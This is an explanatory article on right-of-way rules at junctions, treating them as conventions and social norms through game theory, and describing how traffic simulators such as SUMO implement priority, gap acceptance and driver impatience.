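# Right of way and driver types as a model of social norms in multi-agent traffic simulation

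## Right of way, driver types and traffic simulation explained

Right of way, or priority, is the entitlement to go first when two road users need the same piece of road. Traffic rules assign it, and most drivers respect it most of the time, even when no police are present. This makes it a convenient subject for people who study how social rules work. They simulate roads and drivers and observe who yields to whom. Engineers who develop automated cars run similar simulations because their vehicles have to share junctions with people.

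A T-junction illustrates the problem. In a country where traffic keeps to the right, a car is driving along a main road, and a side road joins from the driver's right. A second car comes up the side road, and its driver wants to turn left across the first car's lane. The two paths cross in an area a few metres wide, called the conflict area. Both cars will reach it at about the same time, so one driver has to yield, which means to slow or wait so that the other can pass first.

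### The priority rules

If the junction has no signs, Article 18 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* requires drivers in countries that keep to the right to give way to vehicles approaching from their right. Countries that keep to the left may set their own priority rules. Section 8 of the German traffic code applies priority from the right to both crossroads and T-junctions. The side-road car comes from the right, so it goes first, even if its road looks minor. However, a car coming off a field or forest track has to wait. In effect, so does a car entering the road from a property or over a lowered kerb, because section 10 of the code requires its driver to rule out any danger to others.

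A yield or stop sign on the side road reverses the order and makes the main road a priority road. Priority also depends on the distance and speed of approaching cars. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21802*, a driver at a stop sign must yield to cars close enough to be an immediate hazard. After yielding, the driver may enter, and the other approaching drivers must then yield.

At an all-way stop, common in North America and rare in Europe, every driver stops and the cars leave in order of arrival. If two cars arrive at the same time, California's *Vehicle Code section 21800* gives priority to the car on the right. At a T-junction with no signs, the same section gives priority in a tie to the car on the continuing road, the opposite of the German result. The table shows which of the two cars goes first under each rule.

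| Rule in force | Both arrive together | Main-road car first by a moment | Side-road car first by a moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signs, Germany | Side-road car | Side-road car | Side-road car |
| No signs, California | Main-road car | Main-road car | Side-road car, once it is in the junction |
| Yield or stop sign on the side road | Main-road car | Main-road car | Main-road car, if it is close |
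| All-way stop, California | Side-road car | Main-road car | Side-road car |

No two rows agree. Dead traffic lights are an odder case. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to treat them like an all-way stop. Yet when two cars tie at a T-junction, section 21800 gives priority to the main-road car if the lights are dead and to the side-road car if every approach has a stop sign. Few drivers are likely to know this.

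Drivers who must give way have to do more than avoid a collision. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, they may not proceed if doing so might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. In Germany, they must also show that they intend to wait, above all by approaching at moderate speed. German drivers who have priority must give it up when the traffic situation requires, and the other driver may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding. The California DMV similarly advises drivers never to assume that others will yield, and to give up priority where that helps prevent a collision.

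### Law, convention and social norm

Every rule in the table is a law that the state sets out explicitly and backs with formal penalties. But fear of a fine is only one of the reasons a driver might wait, and a simulation may reproduce only one of them.

A convention is a regularity that each person prefers to follow as long as the others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the idea in 1969, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a stock example: everyone in the United States drives on the right. Driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it.

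The economist Robert Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, simplifies Lewis's definition and applies it to a crossroads. A pair of actions, one for each driver, is a coordination equilibrium if each driver strictly prefers to do their part when they expect the other to do theirs, and if the same is true of at least one other pair in which both drivers act differently. "Main-road car goes, side-road car waits" qualifies, and so does the reverse. A convention exists when a whole population reliably picks the same equilibrium. Sugden lists three crossroads rules that have each been the convention at some time and place: the driver who will arrive first keeps going, the driver on the less important road gives way, or the driver on the left gives way.

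Lewis also required that the parties' interests mostly coincide. A junction meets this condition less well than the choice of which side of the road to drive on, because each driver at a junction would rather go first, while hardly anyone cares which side a country drives on.

A social norm is a shared standard of what one ought to do, which others expect one to follow and may enforce by approval or sanction. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes norms from conventions by what people expect. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough other people conform. A normative expectation is a belief that enough other people think one ought to conform, and may punish those who do not. A convention requires only empirical expectations and a preference for conforming when those expectations hold, while a social norm also requires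 normative expectations.

Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, classes traffic rules as conventions because following a convention does not conflict with self-interest. That seems correct for keeping to the right but doubtful for priority. A side-road driver who pulls out knowing that the main-road driver will brake saves several seconds by delaying someone else. Bicchieri's 2014 account gives a reason to call this a breach of a norm, because it holds that breaking a convention mainly harms the person who breaks it, while breaking a norm harms others. The honking that follows also looks very much like an informal sanction.

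Watching who waits does not show which of these is at work. Bicchieri remarks that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, so a widespread habit need not involve a norm. When a norm forbids an action, there is usually no behaviour to observe. She therefore asks whether behaviour would change if expectations changed, which a series of experiments can test at the T-junction.

Changing the conditions one at a time can show why drivers yield. The first test is to move the yield sign from the side road to the main road while keeping the cars' positions and speeds the same. If the same car still waits, the drivers were only avoiding a crash. If the order flips, they are following a priority rule, and further tests can show what supports it. Drivers who stop yielding when the police and fines are removed were obeying the law for fear of the penalty. A driver who switches after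 moving to a town where everyone follows the opposite rule was following a convention. The last test is to leave the other drivers' behaviour unchanged but convince the driver that nobody in town minds people pushing in. If the driver now starts to push in, they had been yielding because of normative expectations. A driver who yields through all these changes holds something nearer to a moral rule, which, on Bicchieri's account, people follow regardless of what others do.

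In a simulation, the sign swap takes a line of code, but disapproval is harder because somebody has to build it in. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds it to a grid of cells laid out as cafés, shops and similar places, with no roads. The paper defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by visible sanctions rather than by physical barriers or the agent's own task. A forbidden move still works, but every agent sees the sanction that follows. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, and in every test the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm, so if an agent ignores the norm and takes that route, its violation is always detectable. The strongest language model tested completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of cases. Tests of simulated drivers also need situations in which following the rule requires a different action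 from merely getting through safely.

### Why researchers chose traffic

A crash at a junction is very bad, while a wait lasts a few seconds, and a researcher can measure both. Many social norms have no outcomes this definite to measure.

The content of the rules is also partly arbitrary, which makes them useful for testing whether a group of agents can settle on a rule by itself. If identical drivers on identical roads come to favour the car on the right, no physical advantage explains the choice. But some rules have a practical basis. On a steep road too narrow for two cars to pass, the California DMV gives priority to the car facing uphill, because the driver facing downhill has more control when backing up the hill. Simulated drivers may arrive at that rule because of this difference in control.

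Encounters are also short and mostly between strangers. Sugden points out that the two drivers typically could not have agreed on a rule beforehand, and that they notice the problem too late for useful communication. They can still rely on precedent. On Lewis's account, each driver sees a resemblance between this junction and earlier ones, repeats what worked there, and expects the other to do the same. This fails when the drivers notice different resemblances. Suppose a German visitor to California is on a side road that ends at a junction, and a local driver is approaching from the visitor's left on the through road. Both may go, the visitor because precedent in Germany favors the car coming from the right, and the local because precedent in California favors the through road.

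Much of what sustains social norms elsewhere, such as reputation, gossip and ostracism, has little effect on anonymous drivers who will never meet again. Results from a junction are therefore a poor guide to norms among colleagues or neighbours.

### One step of a simulation

A microscopic simulation computes each vehicle's movement separately, in short time steps, whereas coarser models treat traffic as a flow. The T-junction example uses steps of a tenth of a second and invented but ordinary numbers.

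Each simulated driver first observes the situation. The main-road car is 40 metres from the conflict area and travels at 10 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. The side-road car is stopped at the edge of the main road.

Each driver then decides what to do. The side-road driver has a critical gap of 5 seconds, the shortest time gap in priority traffic that the driver will accept. The available gap is only 4 seconds, so the side-road driver waits. The main-road driver holds a steady speed.

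Next the program moves the cars. It adds acceleration times 0.1 seconds to each car's speed, and then speed times 0.1 seconds to its position. The main-road car advances by one metre and is now 39 metres away. Last, it checks for collisions by testing whether any two cars' outlines overlap. None do, and the next step begins.

Without the priority rule, suppose the side-road driver's only instruction is not to crash. If the driver's car needs 3 seconds to clear the conflict area and the main-road car is 4 seconds away from it, the side-road driver pulls out and nobody collides. The main-road driver probably has to brake hard, which the duty to give way exists to prevent, but a researcher who counts only collisions cannot tell this junction from an orderly one.

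### How simulated drivers learn, and how they differ

An agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to what it does. In the example, a person wrote the policy, which was to wait if the gap is shorter than 5 seconds. In reinforcement learning, the program finds a policy by trial and error. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to favor actions that tend to bring more total reward. A simple reward for driving might add a little for progress and subtract a lot for a crash.

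The choice of reward limits what a researcher can conclude. Li and colleagues write the newcomer's reward in their grid world as *R* = *R*(task) − *λω*, where *ω* is 1 if the agent has just incurred a sanction and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. Bumping into another agent carries a separate penalty, which keeps collisions distinct from norm violations. A driver whose reward covers only progress and crashes has no direct incentive to respect right of way. It may still learn to wait for cars that never stop, and a stable convention can develop from that, but such drivers do not learn to yield from others' disapproval.

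Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do and all of them are learning at once. If side-road drivers begin to wait, main-road drivers learn that they do not need to slow down, which gives side-road drivers more reason to wait. If the agents started out behaving differently, main-road drivers might learn to wait instead.

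In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other agents. The same policy drives both cars at the T-junction and learns both roles, so training needs no human drivers or recordings of them. The weakness is that the copies share their habits, and a driver who learned elsewhere may not understand a habit that works perfectly among copies. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves, and self-play has a somewhat similar structure.

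Many simulations include driver types to represent differences in how real people drive. A driver type is defined by a simulated driver's aims, caution or regard for others, which the researcher sets through parameters. A cautious driver on a side road might wait for a 7-second gap in traffic, while an aggressive one might accept 4 seconds. A considerate driver, unlike a selfish one, takes other drivers' delays into account. These traits must persist from one encounter to the next, so being late for work one morning does not make someone a different type of driver.

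The right-of-way rule determines who is entitled to go first, while a driver's type affects how they behave with or without priority. An aggressive driver can obey every yield sign but still pull into short gaps in traffic. A considerate driver on the main road may stop to let a car out of a side road, which disrupts the order that the drivers behind expected.

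## What game theory says about two drivers at a junction

Stopping to let a car out of a side road may help its driver or confuse everybody, depending on what each driver expects of the other. Game theory is the mathematics of choices in which one person's result depends on what another does. It reduces the T-junction to a small table in which each driver either goes or waits, without knowing what the other has chosen. The main-road driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

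| | Side-road driver goes | Side-road driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road driver goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| Main-road driver waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The −10 stands for a crash. If one driver goes while the other waits, the first gets through at once and earns 3. The other gets through a few seconds later and earns 1. If both wait, they lose time and still have to settle who goes first, so each earns 0. The numbers are illustrative, but their order is realistic.

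### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither driver can gain by changing only their own. If the side-road driver waits, the main-road driver does better by going (3) than by waiting (0). If the main-road driver goes, the side-road driver does better by waiting (1) than by going (−10). It is therefore an equilibrium for the main-road driver to go and the side-road driver to wait, and the same arithmetic with the roles swapped gives another.

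There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers leave it to chance. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. Then:

- going is worth −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 13*p*
- waiting is worth 1*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = *p*

Going and waiting have equal expected payoffs when 14*p* = 3, so *p* = 3/14, or about 21%. If each driver goes with that probability, the other has no reason to prefer either action. Both go in (3/14)² of meetings, or about 4.6%, and both wait in about 62%. Each driver's expected payoff is 3/14, or about 0.21.

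A priority rule does far better. The driver with priority gets 3 and the one who yields gets 1, so someone who is in each position half the time averages 2. Even someone who lives on a side road and always has to yield should prefer the rule to having none, because a payoff of 1 is nearly five times what they would get by leaving it to chance.

A penalty of −10 is very mild for a crash, so the 4.6% does not estimate real crash rates. If the payoff for a crash is −*C*, each driver goes with probability 3/(*C* + 4). With *C* at 1,000, both drivers go in about nine meetings in a million, but both wait in more than 99% of meetings.

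### Why this is not quite chicken

Researchers usually call this kind of encounter chicken, after the contest in which two people drive at each other and the one who swerves loses. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes models of junctions without signals in these terms. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) applies a version of chicken to two cars. In this version, the best outcome for a driver is to go while the other stops, the second best is for both to stop, the third is to stop while the other goes, and the worst is for both to go and crash.

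The middle two payoffs seem to be in the wrong order for a junction. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, assumes that two drivers who both slow down at a crossroads are worse off than if only one had, because they still have to settle who goes first. He calls this a leader game, a name that goes back to Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*. Rapoport found that only four symmetric two-by-two games involve a real conflict of interest, and sorted them by what happens when one player departs from the cautious outcome. In a leader game both players gain, though the one who departs gains more. In chicken, which Rapoport calls the "exploiter" game, the player who departs gains and the other loses.

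The difference between chicken and the junction game affects whether right of way counts as a convention. David Lewis's original definition required an equilibrium in which nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. In chicken, the driver who stops would be better off if the other had stopped too, so the equilibrium doesn't meet the definition. In the junction game, the waiting driver wants the other to go, because otherwise nobody moves. Both equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits meet Lewis's definition.

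### Right of way as a signal

The drivers cannot tell from the table which equilibrium to play, but a signal that both can act on could supply that information. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea now known as correlated equilibrium. A device could pick a pair of actions at random and show each driver only their own. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if, whichever action a driver is shown, taking it gives at least as high an average payoff as any other action, provided the other driver obeys the device.

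*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the traffic light as a familiar example. Suppose a light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver who sees green gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting. A driver who sees red gets 1 by waiting and −10 by going. Both therefore obey the light, and each earns 2 on average. Drivers making independent random choices could not produce this pattern, because if each went half the time, both would go in a quarter of meetings.

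Two drivers can coordinate at a junction without a traffic light if both follow the rule "wait for a car on your right". When their cars approach at right angles, only one driver has the other car on the right, so that driver waits and the other goes. The rule fails when four cars reach a crossroads together, because every driver has a car on the right and everyone waits.

Puelma Touzel, building on work by Morsky and Akçay, treats a norm as a pair of beliefs, one about what a driver should do on seeing each signal and one about what the other driver will do. With two signals and two actions, there are four possible policies (always go, always wait, follow the signal, do the opposite) and so sixteen norms. Some norms are reasonable if the belief about the other driver is true, but fail when both drivers hold them. For example, two drivers who both think "I always go, because others always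 wait" will crash. "Go on green, wait on red" and "wait on green, go on red" each work when both drivers follow them, which shows that the colours have no meaning until people agree on one.

A traffic light can be worth obeying even when it is unreliable. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes faulty lights that can show both drivers green or both drivers red. In the junction game, a driver with a green light should go as long as the chance that the other driver also has a green is below 3/14. A driver with a red light should wait unless the chance that the other driver also has a red is above 11/14.

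All this explains why a self-interested driver would obey, but some models assume obedience. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) represents driving rules at an intersection as limits on how drivers can respond to the lights. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) tests methods for working out drivers' payoffs from their behaviour, and includes a simulation in which a device sends each driver a private recommendation and the drivers follow it. Both are reasonable modelling choices, but simulations that assume obedience give no evidence about why drivers stop at red lights.

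### Right of way as the end of a contest

Biologists reached a similar answer by studying animals that fight over territory. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, asked which behaviours are evolutionarily stable, meaning that if the whole population adopts one, a rare mutant doing something else cannot spread. When two evenly matched animals can see no difference between them, and injury would harm them more than winning would benefit them, the stable behaviour is to escalate the fight with some probability. But if one animal found the territory and the other arrived later, that difference can settle the contest, even if it makes neither animal stronger and the territory no more valuable to either. "Escalate if you were first, retreat if you were second" is stable, and so is the opposite rule, under which the latecomer always wins.

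The same reasoning applies to the T-junction, where the roles are "on the main road" and "on the side road". In a population that gives priority to the main road, drivers average 2 per meeting. A newcomer who ignores the roles and goes with probability 3/14 earns 9/14 on the main road, where the others give way, and −19/14 on the side road, where they do not. The average is about −0.36, so the newcomer's habit will not spread. If a few drivers who use the roles enter a population that chooses at random, they earn 0.21 against the majority, the same as everyone else, but 2 when they meet one another. Their habit therefore spreads, so the random equilibrium is no longer stable once drivers can see who is on which road.

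Real differences between the roles usually affect the payoffs. Suppose the main-road driver is travelling fast and gains 5 from going first, while everything else stays the same. Giving priority to the side road is then wasteful, since the two drivers together earn 4 instead of 6. The rule is still stable, because a main-road driver who refuses to wait gets −10. Maynard Smith and Parker call an outcome paradoxical when the contestant with less to gain wins, and they doubt that such outcomes are common in nature. In one of their models, a population that starts by ignoring the difference can evolve towards the common-sense rule, which favours the contestant with more to gain, but not towards the paradoxical one. Legislators can impose either rule, and Germany's priority from the right at unsigned T-junctions may be an example of a paradoxical one.

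### How one convention comes to prevail

Because two rules are stable, something has to select one for the whole population. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) says a convention has to be what everyone expects, so two drivers who meet daily and have settled into a private routine do not have one. Young (2007) gives a similar example in *Social Norms*, where two people always split a dollar into 43 and 57 cents. Their split is an equilibrium but not a norm, because it is not the usual practice. Likewise, in a simulation, one pair of programs that has learned "car A goes first" has not yet formed a convention.

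Expectations can come from an authority, as when a legislature passes a traffic code, or from analogy with a similar situation. They can also build up from experience, which is the process Young models. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), people know only part of what others have done in the past, choose the best reply to what they know, and occasionally make a mistake. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) gives a version for two separate populations, which could be main-road and side-road drivers. Each driver looks at a random sample of what the other population did recently. The drivers need very little intelligence, so the process is easy to try out with simple learning programs.

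Suppose the main road has priority and each driver remembers ten recent encounters. A main-road driver will start to wait after seeing three side-road drivers push in, because 3/10 is more than 3/14. A side-road driver will start to go only after seeing eight main-road drivers stop, because 8/10 is just over 11/14. It therefore takes fewer pushy drivers than polite ones to upset the convention. With equal payoffs, the opposite convention is equally fragile, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other.

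If the main-road driver gains 5 from going first, it takes four pushy side-road drivers in a sample of ten to upset main-road priority, but still only three pushy main-road drivers to upset side-road priority. Young's results imply that, when mistakes are rare, this difference of one is enough to keep the population at main-road priority nearly all the time in the long run. The long run can be very long, because Young expects conventions to persist for long periods and then change abruptly once enough people have switched. He also expects communities that have little contact to end up with different conventions. The opposite German and Californian rules for a tie at a T-junction fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because both are laws.

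### Aggressive and courteous drivers

So far every driver has responded to what others do. In the next version of the model, a share *a* of side-road drivers are aggressive and always go, while the rest respect the main road's priority. A main-road driver who cannot tell which type is coming expects a payoff of 3(1 − *a*) − 10*a* = 3 − 13*a* from going and *a* from waiting, so waiting is better when *a* is greater than 3/14.

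Courtesy on the main road can instead make going the better choice for the side-road driver. Suppose a share *c* of main-road drivers always wait, while the rest use their priority. For the side-road driver, going is worth 3*c* − 10(1 − *c*) = 13*c* − 10, and waiting is worth 1 − *c*. Going is better when *c* is greater than 11/14, or about 79%. This is equivalent to the general rule that a driver should go only if the chance that the other will go is below 3/14.

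Aggressive drivers on the side road reduce main-road drivers' payoffs well before they reach the threshold. When 10% of side-road drivers are aggressive, a main-road driver's average payoff falls from 3 to 1.7. At the threshold of 3/14, or about one in five, it is 0.21, the same as with no rule, so main-road drivers gain nothing from having priority. Beyond that point they start to wait, the law-abiding side-road drivers notice and begin to go, and the convention reverses.

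Aggression gives no advantage at first, because an aggressive driver who meets someone insisting on priority also gets −10. In a population with no priority rule, this penalty limits the number of aggressive drivers, because always going scores higher than always waiting only while fewer than 3/14 of drivers always go. Maynard Smith and Parker note that a random equilibrium can arise either from individuals who vary their behaviour or from a fixed mixture of individuals who never do. A junction where cars go 21% of the time may therefore contain one type of driver or two. To find out which, a researcher would have to follow the same drivers through several encounters, not just count who went.

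Courteous drivers cause a milder problem as long as nobody can identify them. If 30% of main-road vehicles always stop, side-road drivers should still wait, and three meetings in ten end with both cars standing still. But an automated car is often easy to recognise. If a side-road driver knows that a particular car always yields, the best response is to pull out in front of it every time. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe this as the freezing robot problem: people learn that they can push in front of a vehicle programmed to stop for any obstacle, and it makes little or no progress. The vehicle loses only 2 in a single encounter, the difference between going first and second, but the losses add up over repeated encounters.

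Both thresholds depend heavily on the penalty assigned to a crash. If it is 1,000, main-road drivers should wait once 0.3% of side-road drivers are certain to pull out regardless, and side-road drivers should wait until 99.7% of main-road drivers are certain to stop. In theory, then, a few reckless vehicles have much more influence than many anonymous polite ones. The 21% and 79% thresholds should not be applied to real roads.

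### Two games that look similar

Choosing a side of the road is an easier problem because everyone can follow the same instruction, such as "keep right". Collins (2013), summarizing Sugden's work in *Spontaneous order*, lists three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side at random with equal probability. At a junction, the drivers crash if both go and get stuck if both wait. One has to go while the other waits, so they need a cue that distinguishes them.

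The rule of keeping to one side is also largely self-enforcing, because a driver who breaks it risks a crash. Sugden (2005), in *Spontaneous Order*, observes that British drivers often break the laws on seat belts and on sounding the horn at night, yet almost always keep left. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* adds that this automatic penalty is not always large enough, because a drunk driver on the wrong side neglects the danger to other people.

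The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve than the junction game. In a traffic version, two queues cross, and each driver can hold back or enter the junction without room to leave it. If both hold back, each gets 2. If only one enters, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both enter, they jam the junction and get 1 each. Entering is better whatever the other driver does. No signal can help, because a driver told to hold back does better by ignoring it. An expected fine of more than 1 would make holding back the better choice.

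In one game, a simulated driver that holds back from the crowded junction gives something up, because there is no penalty for entering, whereas in the junction game, a driver that waits for a car that is certain to go is only looking after itself. Self-interest therefore explains why one of the two drivers waits in the junction game, and any evidence of a convention lies in which driver regularly does so.

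### What the table leaves out

Real drivers watch each other slow down rather than choosing once and then discovering the result. A car that is visibly not braking has in effect moved first, and the best reply is to wait, so aggression can succeed on a real road even though it fails in the table. Soni and Fox represent this with a model called Sequential Chicken, which divides the approach into squares. On each turn, both parties choose to advance one square or two. The value of each position is the equilibrium value of a two-by-two game whose four payoffs are the values of the possible next positions, so a computer can solve the whole approach by working back from the end. The chance of yielding on any turn rises towards one half as the two get closer. Once one slows and the other does not, the order is settled. A vehicle that follows this strategy always has a small chance of not yielding,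 so people cannot exploit it with certainty.

In a test of the model, 27 pedestrians each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. Their yielding fitted the model best when the penalty for a collision was equivalent to only 3 seconds of their time, although one would expect the figure for a real collision to be something like millions of seconds. The pedestrians had little to fear, because the vehicle was very slow and a passenger could stop it at once. Three of them said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger. The experiment supports the form of the model, but it cannot show what risks people would take with ordinary traffic.

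The table also assumes that drivers know their role. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights become more frequent when contestants cannot read the cue reliably. If each driver at the junction independently mistakes their role 5% of the time, both go in 4.75% of meetings, slightly more often than with no rule. Their average payoff is still much higher, at about 1.3, because they hardly ever both wait. If the error rate rises above about 12%, a driver who seems to have priority should no longer rely on it. Soni and Fox point out that perfect perception would remove the contest entirely, because one party would always be slightly closer and both would know it.

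Finally, the game has no bystanders, and its payoff table includes only one reason to yield, the wish to coordinate. A penalty is easy to add. If a side-road driver who takes the main road's priority expects a penalty of *f*, from fines or angry honking, the share of courteous main-road drivers needed to tempt them out rises from 11/14 to (11 + *f*)/14. Once *f* reaches 3, they gain nothing by going even when every main-road driver stops. Guilt would have the same effect, and so would concern for the other driver's payoff, which researchers measure as social value orientation. It is much harder to explain why a bystander would bother to honk. Young notes that people sometimes punish strangers even when doing so leaves them considerably worse off, and that the reasons are still debated.

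## How priority rules are written into simulated drivers

In most traffic simulators, a programmer writes the priority rule into the simulated driver, which waits because the code requires it and not because of any payoff. The program usually finds the piece of road that two paths share, determines which path has priority, predicts when each vehicle will occupy the shared piece, and makes the vehicle without priority brake unless the gap is long enough.

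SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is a convenient example because it is open source, so anyone can read how it carries out each step. *SUMO's Road Intersection Model* (Erdmann and Krajzewicz, 2014) describes how SUMO handled junctions, and the developers have kept changing this since.

### Finding the conflict area and ranking the paths

According to PTV Group's *Using conflict areas*, the commercial simulator Vissim marks a conflict area wherever two stretches of road overlap. It leaves out overlaps of half a metre or less and places where one road runs more than a metre above the other, as on a bridge. The user then chooses which road has right of way or leaves the area passive, so that it doesn't affect vehicles.

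SUMO can assign right of way automatically. Its *PlainXML*, the guide to its road-network files, lists the junction types a user can choose. At a "priority" junction, the program sorts the roads by a priority number, speed limit and number of lanes. The two incoming roads ranked highest get right of way, and traffic on the others has to wait. At a "right_before_left" junction, vehicles yield to traffic from the right. At a "left_before_right" junction, they yield to traffic from the left. The developers know of only one place that needs this type, Madagascar, where cars keep to the right but yield to the left. At an "unregulated" junction, nobody yields, and SUMO does not check for collisions inside it.

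At the T-junction, switching from "priority" to "right_before_left" reverses which of the two cars goes first. If the user chooses neither, SUMO guesses a type, which according to the guide may not be what the user intended. Researchers who import a map and accept the defaults may therefore be studying a priority rule they did not choose.

### Deciding whether the gap is long enough

Suppose a car on the main road, which has priority, is 75 metres from the conflict area and travelling at 15 metres per second. It will arrive in 75/15 = 5 seconds. A side-road driver with a critical gap of 4 seconds pulls out, and one with a critical gap of 6 seconds waits for the next gap.

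SUMO's *Intersections* explains that a vehicle with right of way crosses a junction without slowing unless another vehicle is still on the junction and in the way. A vehicle without right of way prepares to brake until it is a set distance from the junction, then checks for conflicting traffic of higher rank and either brakes or accelerates across.

The check itself is in SUMO's source code. Let *A* be the time at which a vehicle will reach the conflict area and *L* the time at which it will have left. If the paths only cross, the side-road car may go in either of two cases:

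- the main-road car will already have left: *L*(main) < *A*(side)
- the side-road car will have left with time to spare: *A*(main) > *L*(side) + *g*

Otherwise, the car has to wait. The margin *g* is set by jmTimegapMinor, which defaults to 1 second. If the two cars will end up in the same lane, the program also checks that their speeds are compatible and that the second car leaves the same margin behind the first.

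In the example, the side-road car is standing at the edge of the main road and needs 3 seconds to clear the conflict area. With the default margin of 1 second, it goes, because the 5-second gap is longer than the 4 seconds it requires. With a margin of 3 seconds, it waits, because it then requires 6 seconds. These settings reproduce the drivers with critical gaps of 4 and 6 seconds. But a lorry that needs 4.5 seconds to clear the area would also wait, even with the default margin, so an observer could easily mistake its driver for a cautious one.

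Little evidence supports the default margin of 1 second. In 2018 a user asked on a SUMO mailing list for a realistic value, quoting a German guideline that gives 6.7 seconds for the first car in a queue to cross a priority road and 3.3 seconds for a car following it. Jakob, a SUMO developer, replied that the setting covers only part of the gap and that the program computes other parts from factors such as the shape of the junction. He assumed that the default was "not too far off" but knew of no attempt to calibrate it.

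Other simulators differ mainly in how much they take into account. Aimsun's vehicles check the path and speed of higher-priority traffic as they approach a stop line, and adjust their speed to avoid a collision. Vissim offers an older method, called priority rules, which tests only for a minimum time gap and clear distance. PTV Group's *Modeling stop signs and toll counters* recommends conflict areas instead, because they also account for the vehicles' lengths and acceleration. Stop signs are a separate object in Vissim and make every vehicle halt for at least one time step, even on an empty road.

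Default drivers can also give way too often. Zhang, Wagner and colleagues compared SUMO with observations of a real junction where the paths of cars and bicycles cross. The bicycle went first in 74% of cases at the real junction, but in close to 90% in SUMO's default model. Their replacement model estimates the order 20 metres before the crossing point and slows down whoever is due second. It overcorrected, bringing the figure nearer to 50%.

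### Impatience and ignoring priority

SUMO's drivers become less willing to wait as time passes. SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes* defines impatience as

*I* = max(0, min(1, *I*₀ + *w*/180))

where *w* is the number of seconds the driver has been waiting and *I*₀ is a starting value that the user can set for each type of vehicle. It is 0 by default. The user can also change the 180 seconds. At *I* = 0, a driver makes only those manoeuvres that do not force anyone else to slow down. At *I* = 1, the driver takes any gap that avoids a collision, even if the other vehicle has to brake as hard as it can.

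Impatience changes when the driver expects the other car to arrive. The program calculates when the main-road car would arrive if it braked at a fraction *I* of its normal maximum, and takes a weighted average of that time and its unhindered arrival time. If such braking would stop the car before the junction, the program adds 30 seconds to its arrival time instead.

The driver who needs 6 seconds and has just refused a gap of 5 will have an *I* of 1/3 after a minute without a better gap. If the main-road car can normally brake at up to 4.5 m/s², the program allows for 1.5 m/s², which would stop it from 15 metres per second in exactly 75 metres. The assumed arrival time is then (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 35 = 15 seconds, so the driver pulls out into a 5-second gap. The main-road car doesn't have to brake, because the side-road car is gone after 3 seconds. After two minutes, though, the driver will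 accept a gap of only 2.5 seconds, and the main-road car has to slow down.

SUMO's impatience setting ranges from something like the duty in the *Convention on Road Traffic*, which forbids drivers who must give way from making others brake abruptly, to only avoiding collisions. SUMO also sets impatience to its maximum when a car is too close to the junction to stop, which is sensible because refusing the gap would no longer help.

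A user can make drivers ignore priority. The setting jmIgnoreFoeProb is the probability that a driver disregards a vehicle with right of way, and a companion setting limits this to vehicles at or below a certain speed. That speed defaults to 0, so if a user raises the probability alone, drivers disregard only stationary vehicles. Other settings let drivers ignore vehicles already on the junction, run red lights, or block the junction when the road beyond is full.

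SUMO applies the probability of ignoring another car at every time step. With a value of 0.1 and steps of one second, a driver has a 10% chance of ignoring the other car each second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the chance of ignoring it at least once in a second is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same value makes a driver much more reckless in a simulation with shorter steps, so two studies that report it without the step length are not comparable.

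All these drivers pass the first test for norm-following, because they change their behaviour when the sign moves. The other tests cannot be applied to a standard SUMO driver, because it has no fear of fines and no beliefs about what other people expect.

### When everybody has to wait

When four cars reach a crossroads together under priority to the right, each must wait for the one on its right, so a program that applies the rule literally will leave them waiting forever.

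Three cars can end up waiting for each other at a T-junction with no signs. One car is going straight along the main road, a second is turning left out of the side road, and a third is coming the other way along the main road and turning left into the side road. The first car yields to the second, which is on its right. The second yields to the third for the same reason. The third has nobody on its right, but it must let oncoming traffic pass before turning left, so it waits for the first.

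Human drivers also find these deadlocks awkward, and earlier research found that they prefer not to go first. Strelau and Deml studied whether drivers recognise a deadlock and how this affects what they do. They showed participants videos of a T-junction, filmed from the driver's position on each of the three approaches, with two other vehicles arriving at the same moment.

One car can break the deadlock by giving up its right of way. If the car from the east yields, the car from the south, which was waiting for it, can go, followed by those from the west and north. The car that yielded goes last, which may be why drivers are reluctant to yield. SUMO's gap check can represent this because it ignores any approaching vehicle that is not currently set to pass.

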